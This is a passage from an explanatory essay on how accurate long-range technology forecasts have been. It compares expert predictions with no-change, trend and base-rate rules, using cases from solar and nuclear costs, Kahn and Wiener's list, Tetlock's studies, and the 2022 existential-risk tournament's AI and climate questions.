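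Zielonka and Trutnevyte (2025), in *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, tested 72 variants of S-curve models in hindcasts on European countries. Variants using the symmetrical logistic curve did worst on average. Even after weighting the variants by past accuracy, they found that solar panels, heat pumps and battery cars tended to exceed the central forecasts for 2017 to 2022, while wind power was close to them and biogas fell short. Raising all the forecasts would therefore have made those for solar panels more accurate but those for biogas less so.

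Wagenvoort uses the shapes of 120 historical growth curves to correct for the bias. The median forecast for solar is then about 80,000 TWh a year in 2050, with a 90% range from 13,000 to 470,000. Wind has grown more slowly, and its median is about 5,000, with a range from 4,000 to 17,000. The top of the solar range is 36 times the bottom, so the forecast can be consistent with very different energy plans.

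### Nuclear power

Way and colleagues point out that nuclear power spread in the 1970s about as fast as solar has in recent decades, then levelled off. Its costs never fell as solar's did. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled, and that forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Forecasts that far out were no better than assuming constant costs.

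Nuclear electricity is one of the 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped, but unlike the others it had a strong upward trend. Their test looked only for falling costs, so it counted nuclear as having no trend. Over 20 years of data, the estimated drift is 13% a year upwards and the noise is 22%, a ratio of 0.59. With 19 past changes and correlated noise, a trend is worth extending when this ratio is above 0.32, so extending the increase would have been a better forecast than assuming no change.

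Farmer and Lafond wrote in 2015 that even assuming constant nuclear costs seemed optimistic. They mentioned Hinkley Point C, a British nuclear plant then due to open in 2023. In January 2024 its owner, EDF, put the opening at 2029 or later and the construction cost at £31 billion to £35 billion in 2015 prices, up from £18 billion when the project won approval.

One explanation is that factories make solar cells and batteries by the million, while builders assemble reactors on site, in small numbers and under local rules. Atouife and Jenkins argue that improvements made in a factory can lower costs everywhere, while what builders learn on site often helps only one country. Nuclear costs have risen worldwide, though South Korea has learned to build reactors more cheaply. Way and colleagues report, however, that modularity accounts for only a small fraction of the differences between technologies.

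These traits could still help where there is no cost record to extrapolate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which experts rated how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, instead of predicting its cost. The researchers used the record of similar technologies to convert these ratings into learning rates. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The costs of all three fell, so this result does not yet show that the method would have predicted nuclear power's rising costs.

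## Long-range predictions of inventions and of machine performance

A no-change forecast of a reactor's cost repeats the latest figure. The same rule can be applied to predictions of inventions, where there is no figure to repeat. Given the prediction that people will be able to hibernate by the year 2000, a forecaster who expects no change answers "not by that date", because nobody can hibernate yet, and gives the same answer to every other prediction of something new.

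If 45% of the predictions on a list come true in time, a forecaster who rejected them all is right about the other 55%. Rejecting every prediction is therefore more accurate than the list whenever fewer than half come true in time. This assumes that every entry describes something that did not exist when the list appeared, and that the judges check only whether it existed by the stated date. In several of the studies below, one of these assumptions does not hold.

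### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, co-founder of the Hudson Institute, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. The book, which helped found professional futurism, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight experts rate every entry.

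*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the scale on which judges rated the predictions. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that came true, a 2 a good one that came true, a 3 one that might still come true, a 4 one that was wrong, and a 5 one that made the judge wonder what the two forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the predictions had an average rating of 2 or lower and so counted as accurate. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the pervasive business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

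| Field | List right | "None of this will happen" right |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and communication | about 80% | about 20% |
| Each of the other eight fields | about 50% or less | about 50% or more |
| All 100 entries | about 45% | about 55% |

Bell Labs' abstract of Albright's paper lists the other eight fields as infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. A forecaster who rejected every entry would have matched or beaten Kahn and Wiener in each of these fields, but would have been wrong on four out of five entries in computing.

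Counting right and wrong answers ignores how confident the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the entries. If that means they gave each entry a probability of about 92.5%, their Brier score is 0.47. A forecaster who gives every entry a 0% chance scores 0.45. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout, so both were badly overconfident. On the computing entries alone, however, Kahn and Wiener score 0.18 and the 0% forecaster scores 0.80.

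Albright attributes the success in computing to the fact that capabilities were already rising and costs already falling steadily in 1967. Anyone who expected this to continue could infer that businesses would one day use computers everywhere. There was no comparable trend for hibernation. Albright offered this explanation after seeing the results, but researchers studying other sets of forecasts have also found that predictions about computing do better than most.

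### How much depends on the judges

The gap between 45% and 55% is small compared with the uncertainty in the grading. Under Albright's rule, an entry that seven judges rated 2 and one rated 3 failed because its average was 2.125, although seven of the eight thought it had come true. An entry that four judges rated 1 and four rated 3 passed with an average of 2.

Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, graded the same 100 entries and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. If the close ones count, the list was right 74% of the time, compared with 26% for a blanket forecast that none of the entries would occur.

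Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, also warned against reading much into the score. The judges disagreed most about ambiguous entries such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were, so it is hard to know which predictions were bold and which were obvious. Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

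Muehlhauser nevertheless concluded that they had been hugely overconfident. The book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which the two would have accepted even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought the innovations on the first list were more likely, they must have given them probabilities above 83%.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions made by Americans in that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of no change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. People presumably predicted no change mainly where others expected change, so the comparison tests selected no-change forecasts and not the rule of always predicting no change.

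### Quantitative methods and experts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) looked for features that accurate forecasts share. They used about 300 technology forecasts, each with a predicted date, and counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of that date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003.

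Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time and longer ones 14%, according to a summary in Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

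A prediction can fail because the invention arrives early, so a success rate of 14% does not mean that "not by that date" would have been right 86% of the time. Suppose someone in 1970 predicts an invention for 2000 and it arrives in 1985. The prediction fails because the permitted window runs from 1991 to 2009, but the forecast that the invention would not exist by 2000 fails too.

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew on 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population to space technology. The reports contained 761 forecasts specific enough to assess. The researchers could verify 435 of them, and dropped 12 with extreme errors before the main analysis. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

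| Method | Forecasts | Right within the window | Event had happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trend | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Experts | 58 | 17% | 33% |
| Random guess | – | 21% | – |

Contrary to the earlier conclusion, the experts did worst here at predicting both whether developments would happen and when. However, nearly all their forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the result may reflect that report more than experts in general. Accuracy also did not fall at longer horizons. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that.

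The 21% success rate for a random guess assumes that a guesser picks a horizon between 1 and 36 years and that the event falls anywhere in a span of 59 years. The permitted window for an average guess covers about 12 of those years. Mullins concluded that every method beats guessing, but the statistical test cannot support this for the experts. The test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and checked whether the data ruled that out. The experts' 17% success rate on 58 forecasts was too close to 21% to rule it out, but this does not show that they were better than guessing.

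Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found these random baselines unconvincing. For numerical forecasts, a no-change forecast or a trend would have been a harder test, and both are easy to calculate. One of the reports predicted in 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It actually reached about 6.1 billion, so the report was off by about 0.2 billion. A no-change forecast would have been off by 2 billion, and an extension of the early 1970s growth rate, just under 2% a year, by about 0.6 billion. The report was more accurate than the trend because it allowed for slower growth.

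### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, two senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a result much more favourable to experts. They extracted 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020, such as "a mortar round will be precision guided", from a novel, a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book and an army study, all dating from 1991 to 2000. Ten senior army scientists made 637 assessments of these forecasts on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, a system anywhere in the world had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally.

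The mean score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for the 38 statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. The lowest-scoring category was weapons fired at visible targets, at 0.50. A forecaster who answered "not by 2020" to everything would have scored roughly 0.25 overall and close to zero on sensing, but about as well as the experts on those weapons. At least two statements were no-change forecasts that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, though other sources on the list predicted both.

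Much of the gap between 0.76 and the 14% in Fye's study comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti gave full credit for any arrival up to 2020, however early, and partial credit for partial success. They left out statements too vague to assess. They also turned "possible, if research succeeds" into "will be available", which worked against the forecasters. By another measure, 89% of the statements correctly pointed to a promising area of research, but few serious research topics would fail that test. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) therefore gives the accuracy as 76% or better, depending on the definition.

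Some of the successful predictions described things that already existed. One was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s. A no-change forecast would also have been correct in such cases.

### Vague wording and selected lists

The 1964 RAND report has the same problem. It predicted that the military would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, but soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942. It also predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be.

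Even a precise forecast can be ambiguous. In 1977 forecasters wrote that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. By government figures, new cars averaged about 28.5 that year and all cars on the road about 22, so the forecast was right only if it referred to new cars.

The forecasts that researchers can score are also not a representative sample of all the forecasts made. Mullins could not verify 43% of the assessable ones, and nobody knows whether those did better or worse. Kahn and Wiener's list attracted attention because the book was famous, and a 1964 essay by Isaac Asimov drew press coverage fifty years later because so much of it looked right. A fairer sample would still omit the technologies that forecasters failed to mention, a gap that Kott and Perconti point out. None of these studies counts them, although a surprise weapon can matter more to an army than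 a wrong prediction.

Formal tests of trend methods are also rare. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched for studies that extrapolated a technology's performance. They started from 5,498 search results and ended with 25 papers that met their criteria, which included testing the forecasts against data held back from the fitting.

### Aircraft speed and processor clocks

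Forecasts of machine performance, like forecasts of solar costs, start from a number and often a long trend. The National Research Council, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), advised forecasters to consider what had driven a trend, because extrapolation becomes much harder when those forces change. Such changes affected both the top speed of aircraft and the clock frequency of processors, the number of cycles a chip completes each second.

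The official air speed record reached 822 miles per hour (mph) in August 1955, having risen by an average of 16 mph a year since 1903. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised it to 1,132 mph in 1956. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) treats this flight as a sudden jump equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, and puts the later growth at 129 mph a year. The table compares two hindcasts with the record.

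| Forecast made in | For | No change (mph) | Trend (mph) | Record (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 1965 | 822 | 982 | 2,070 |
| 1965 | 1976 | 2,070 | 3,490 | 2,193 |

Extending the trend in the air speed record from 1955 gave a forecast that was far too slow, though still better than assuming no change. From 1965, the trend forecast was far too fast, and the no-change forecast was within 6%. The record set by an SR-71 spy plane in 1976 still stands half a century later. At more than three times the speed of sound, air friction heats an aircraft beyond what aluminium can withstand, and satellites and missiles took over some of the jobs for which air forces had wanted speed. In the 1960s, the US Federal Aviation Administration foresaw a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but airlines flew only 14 Concordes and stopped flying them in 2003.

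Clock frequency grew by about 50% a year from 1993, when the fastest Intel desktop chip ran at 66 megahertz, to 2001, when it reached 2 gigahertz. Chip makers published a shared roadmap in 2001 that already assumed slower growth.

| Forecast made in 2001 | For 2010 (GHz) | For 2016 (GHz) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Industry roadmap | 11.5 | 28.8 |
| 50% a year | 77 | 880 |
| Actual, fastest desktop chips | about 3.8 | about 4.2 |

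The no-change forecast was too low by a factor of about two in both years. The roadmap was too high by a factor of three in the first year and seven in the second, although leading chip engineers wrote it. In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz processor and began putting several slower cores on each chip.

The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage times the clock frequency. When engineers shrank a transistor to 0.7 times its width, capacitance and voltage fell by the same factor, and the frequency could rise by a factor of 1.4. Power per transistor fell to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. The transistor also took up half the area, so the chip ran no hotter. By the early 2000s engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With voltage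 fixed, the same shrink left power per transistor about the same (0.7 × 1.4) on half the area, so heat per square millimetre doubled.

Semiconductor engineers were discussing this limit before the trend broke, so a forecaster who asked them could have expected a slowdown, though not predicted its date. The number of transistors per chip kept growing at close to its old rate for years. A forecast made in 2001 could therefore be very accurate or wrong by a factor of 20, depending on which measure of the same chips it extended.

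### Jumps above the trend

Trends can also break upwards, as the air speed record did in 1956. Such a jump leaves both no-change and trend forecasts too low, but the no-change forecast is further off. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for past cases of such jumps to judge how likely AI is to make one.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. If a quantity that had been growing by two units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. But in many cases the earlier trend was too irregular to say what should have come next. Only 12 trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both larger than a century and clearly outside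 the previous pattern.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and describes its result as a loose upper bound, so those 12 trends do not mean that a third of all technologies have such jumps. Large, clear jumps came about once per thousand years of trend history covered, although the early data are often poor. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a contest in 2012. It did not look for stalls like those in aircraft speed and clock frequency.

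Some jumps in a record could have been predicted by following a related quantity. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aircraft improved steadily for years without affecting the record speed for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When their range became long enough in 1919, the record rose about fourfold at once. The same thing happened with missiles in 1957. A ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so a forecaster who had extended the trend in rocket speed could have expected the record to jump.

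The size of other jumps depends on which curve the researcher fits to past data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was around 400 years ahead of its time if the size of ships had been growing exponentially. But British warships had grown faster than that, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early against the curve that best fitted two centuries of shipbuilding. That curve reached infinity in the late 1860s, so it would have given an impossible forecast within a decade. About forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

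## Experts against simple rules: Tetlock's study and the 2022 existential-risk tournament

Kahn and Wiener did not give a probability for each of their hundred innovations, so later graders had to guess how sure they had been. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for probabilities in advance, and he scored simple rules on the same questions. He ran the study for almost 20 years from the mid-1980s and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, held a tournament on threats to humanity and compared its participants with two rules, a no-change forecast and a trend forecast.

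### Three answers to each question

Tetlock's 284 participants earned their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They included journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts, and most had doctorates. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) puts the number of predictions at about 29,000. Other sources give about 82,000, probably because they count the probability of each possible answer separately.

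Most questions had three possible answers: no change, more of something, or less of it. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of economic growth, which could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Participants rated each answer from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10.

The middle answer is a no-change forecast with a margin. For numerical variables, Tetlock centred it on the latest value and extended it to each side by half the standard deviation of the variable's recent history. In the example, growth had been 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If growth follows a bell curve around 2.5%, the next value falls in the middle range 38% of the time and on each side of it 31% of the time. A forecaster with no other information can hardly do better than to give the three answers equal odds.

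Other questions were more lopsided. If growth had just been 5.5% in a country where it usually varies around 2.5%, the middle range would run from 4.75% to 6.25%, and "less" would be the right answer 93% of the time. For the borders of a stable country, the middle answer would nearly always be right. So whether no change was a good forecast depended on the variable and on how unusual its latest value was.

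Tetlock compared the experts with four kinds of rule:

| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Equal odds | One third for each answer |
| Base rate | The share of similar past cases in which each answer was right |
| Extrapolation | The country's latest trend continues; a cautious version hedges and an aggressive one does not |
| Statistical model | A prediction from past values of the variable and of related ones |

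He nicknamed the equal-odds rule the chimpanzee, after an animal throwing darts at the three answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. A forecaster can do well on one and badly on the other.

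Suppose that 30 of 100 possible coups take place. Forecaster A gives every one a 30% chance. Forecaster B gives 30 of them an 80% chance, and 18 of those happen; B gives the other 70 a 20% chance, and 12 of those happen. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, who also wrote on weather baselines, showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = variability + calibration error − discrimination.

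Variability depends only on how often the event happens, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency.

| | Variability | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
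| Forecaster B | 0.210 | 0.013 | 0.039 | 0.184 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between countries, and Forecaster B is more accurate despite being overconfident. B's discrimination divided by the variability is 18%, the share of the variation in outcomes that B's forecasts account for.

### How the experts scored

The experts scored better on discrimination than forecasts that gave every outcome equal odds, but worse on calibration because they were too confident. Which did better overall depends on how much weight each score gets. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the experts struggled to beat base rates on questions about changes of leader, changes of policy and the economy. Specialists also struggled to do better in their own field than experts from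 other fields.

The extrapolation rules outperformed people more clearly. On the measure that gives Forecaster B 18%, the best human forecasters in the study scored at most about 20%, while crude extrapolation scored 25 to 30% and the statistical models averaged 47%. Tetlock found no area in which people clearly outperformed even the crude rules.

CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, describes the better experts as self-critical and readier to change their minds after a mistake. It says the worse ones held to a doctrine and preferred simple explanations. Tetlock called the first group foxes and the second hedgehogs, after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The hedgehogs did worst on long-term forecasts in their own field, where they had the most knowledge to support a bold story. The foxes were better calibrated, but the statistical models still did much better than they did.

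Some readers took the book to show that experts are useless. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock calls it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use the book as a reason to ignore expert opinion on Brexit, as the British politician Michael Gove had done. The study compared experts' forecasts of outcomes with those of simple rules. It did not test how well experts explain events or advise on the effects of a policy, and simple rules can do neither.

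### Objections to the questions

The economist Bryan Caplan, whose criticism Collins discusses, objected that the questions were too hard to be a fair test of what experts know. Tetlock had left out questions with obvious answers, on which the experts would have done well. Caplan also noted that the experts easily beat Berkeley undergraduates who answered some of the same questions after a short briefing.

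This is a good reply to the claim that experts know no more than a chimpanzee, but it is weaker against the other rules. An expert would have been right that Iceland was not about to build nuclear weapons, and so would a forecast based on no change or on base rates. Adding easy questions would have widened the experts' lead over equal odds but barely changed how they compared with the other rules.

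The review on the blog Bayesian Investor raised a different problem. A statistical model that predicts a variable from its past values needs a numerical series. Inflation has one, but the reviewer could not see what the series would be for the end of apartheid. The models' 47% probably comes in large part from quantities such as inflation or public spending, which are fairly easy to predict from their past values. It is weak evidence of how well a formula would have predicted a revolution.

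In *Judging Judgment*, his 2010 reply to Tetlock, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued that rules need not be simple to beat experts. He wrote that certain forecasting models had beaten both expert judgment and rival models in hundreds of published real-time forecasts. He had a stake in the result, since he is known for his own game-theoretic models of political bargaining.

### Slow changes over 25 years

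Most of the study's forecasts looked one to five years ahead. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked some participants about changes up to 25 years away, and the answers became fully known only in 2022. Useful questions over that span are neither too hard to predict, like the name of the US president in 25 years, nor trivial, so Tetlock and colleagues wanted variables that change in 5 to 25% of cases over 25 years. They asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would see their borders change.

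A no-change forecast is hard to beat on such questions. If a share p of countries change, a forecaster who gives every country a 0% chance of change has a Brier score of p. A forecaster who knows the base rate and gives every country a chance of p scores p(1 − p). If p is 5%, the scores are 0.05 and 0.0475, and if p is 25%, they are 0.25 and 0.19. To do much better, a forecaster has to know which countries are more likely to change.

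Specialists beat generalists at forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy also declined faster on borders as forecasts reached further ahead, and specialists had shown no advantage there at shorter range. Both results come from small samples and a rushed exercise with a crude measure of expertise, as the researchers acknowledge. They also depend on how history turned out. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

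Long horizons bring a further difficulty, because small risks add up. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens within T years is 1 − 0.99ᵀ.

| Years | Correct chance | Adding 1% a year | Leaving it at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% | 1% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 25% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% | 1% |

People tend to underestimate how fast such risks build up. The correct column also assumes no change, but in the yearly risk. Forecasting that the event will not happen is a much stronger claim, and over a century that forecast would be wrong more often than right.

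### Choosing better forecasters

Tetlock then studied whether some people forecast reliably better than others. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a contest in which five teams forecast the answers to hundreds of geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. After each year it picked out its most accurate forecasters, about the top 2%, and called them superforecasters. Their lead persisted in later years, so it was not just luck. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) studies how past performance and personal traits help to identify such people.

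The project also gave some volunteers a short course on how to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates, and extrapolate when a variable was continuous. Training and teamwork reduced their average overconfidence from about 3 percentage points to 1. So these forecasters did better partly because they used the rules that had beaten the experts in 2005.

The success of the superforecasters does not overturn the earlier result, because the contest differed from the 2005 study in several ways. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones whose sensible answers lay between 10% and 90%. Forecasters could revise their answers as news came in. The contest measured the teams against a control group of other people and was not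 designed to test them against a trend or a no-change rule. (The institute's 2026 statement that several AI models now match superforecasters is a separate matter, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from the company that grew out of the project, disputes it.)

A later test did include such rules. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, gave teams of social scientists past data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and asked them to predict monthly values over a year. On average the teams were no more accurate than the historical mean, a no-change forecast or a straight line. Teams did better when they had expertise in the subject, based their forecasts on past data and used simpler models.

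### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. They answered questions about artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with horizons from about two years to the end of the century. They worked partly in teams and earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about the risk of human extinction could change one another's minds, and whether people who made accurate short-run forecasts tended to hold particular views about the long run.

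By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups' accuracy on them in standard deviations, so that questions about percentages, dollars and tonnes can be combined. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

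The institute then ran a no-change rule and a trend rule on the same questions. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

Taking the median of many forecasts reduces the forecasters' individual errors but not the errors they share. Suppose that all forecasters share an error b, and that each adds an independent error of typical size s. An individual's expected squared error is b² + s², and that of the average of n forecasts is b² + s²/n. With b = 1 and s = 2, these are 5 for an individual and 1.05 for the average of 80 forecasts, so a rule with a squared error below 1 would still be more accurate. A median behaves in much the same way. Participants in the tournament did share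 errors, since on average they underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

### AI progress

Four of the resolved questions concerned tests of AI ability. Three used the benchmarks MATH (competition problems for high-school students), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

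| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer on all four, but they also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030.

A no-change forecast would have done worse than either group on the three benchmarks. The best score on a benchmark can rise but not fall, so the latest score is the lowest sensible forecast, and it has the largest error when the outcome is above nearly everyone's forecast. On the Olympiad, a rule that gave no chance to a gold medal by 2025 would have had a Brier score of 1. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance, which scores 0.95, and the experts gave it 8.6%, which scores 0.84, so both did only a little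 better than the rule.

Extending the trend would have done better on the benchmarks, provided the forecaster allowed for the ceiling of 100%. For the Olympiad, forecasters had no series to extend because no AI system had yet competed for a medal. They could have followed a related quantity, such as scores on easier mathematics problems, much as rocket speeds would have helped to predict the record for crossing the Atlantic.

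The participants also expected spending on AI to grow much more slowly than it had been growing. Hadshar and the institute compared the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's assumptions in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch AI, a research group, had extrapolated past growth in the cost of training the largest models.

| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
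| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |

At the superforecasters' rates, the largest run would cost about $50 million to $65 million in 2030. At Epoch's rates, it would cost about $470 million to $5.6 billion. Participants who gave low figures argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that growth could not continue much longer, and that large companies were cutting costs.

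The first of these arguments rested on an out-of-date figure. Epoch's $60 million estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, during the tournament. OpenAI did not announce the model until March 2023, so the participants could not have known its cost. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was therefore already too low when they submitted it. Out-of-date starting values had caused the same problem in exchange-rate forecasts. Later forecasts of AI progress have been closer, and in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* the medians were mostly near the outcome.

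### Climate technology

The participants made the opposite mistake about two young climate technologies, green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity) and direct air capture (machines that remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere).

| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen, cost per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Direct air capture, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

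The experts had been closer on AI but were further off here. In both fields they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which helped them only where progress was fast. This is one reason the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

For direct air capture, the no-change forecast was almost exactly right. The International Energy Agency put the total capacity of plants operating in 2022 at about 0.01 million tonnes a year, and the outcome for 2024 was the same to two decimal places. The superforecasters' median was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Forecasters may have relied on companies' plans. Occidental Petroleum was building a plant in Texas to capture up to 0.5 million tonnes a year, and in 2022 it expected to open it in late 2024, but the opening was delayed. With so few plants, a single delay could decide whether the no-change forecast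 was right.

The comparison for hydrogen is less clear, because cost estimates vary with electricity prices and location. The agency's range for 2021 was roughly $3 to $8 a kilogram. A forecast of $5.50, the middle of that range, would have missed the 2024 figure by $2, while the superforecasters missed by $3 and the experts by $4. Part of the miss may come from comparing estimates that use different methods.

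Many forecasters were presumably thinking of solar panels, whose costs had fallen for decades, but green hydrogen and direct air capture had almost no record of falling costs by 2022. The no-change forecast suits young technologies like these until enough plants exist to show a trend. For AI benchmarks, where large gains had already come in quick succession, the trend was the better starting point. A third group of questions was about rare events, such as the use of biological or nuclear weapons, and for these the most useful rule is a base rate for the period in question.

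### How much 38 questions can show

The institute explains the success of the simple rules partly by the choice of questions: many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about slow-moving variables whose trends persisted. The no-change rule has a built-in advantage on the unlikely events. If 20 such events each have a true chance of 5%, there is a 36% probability that none of them happens. The rule's forecast of 0% then gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while the correct forecast of 5% scores 0.0025. Over many such sets of questions, the correct forecast has the better (lower) average score, 0.0475 against 0.050, but the difference is too small for one tournament to reveal. Under a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the rule would receive an infinite penalty the first time an event occurred.

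The number of questions is also small. Two equally good methods should each be more accurate on about 19 of 38 independent questions, and one would have to be more accurate on at least 26 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the questions were not independent, since the three benchmark questions and the Olympiad question all depended largely on how fast language models improved after 2022. If the 38 questions carried only as much information as 15 independent ones, a method would need to be more accurate on at least 12 of the 15.

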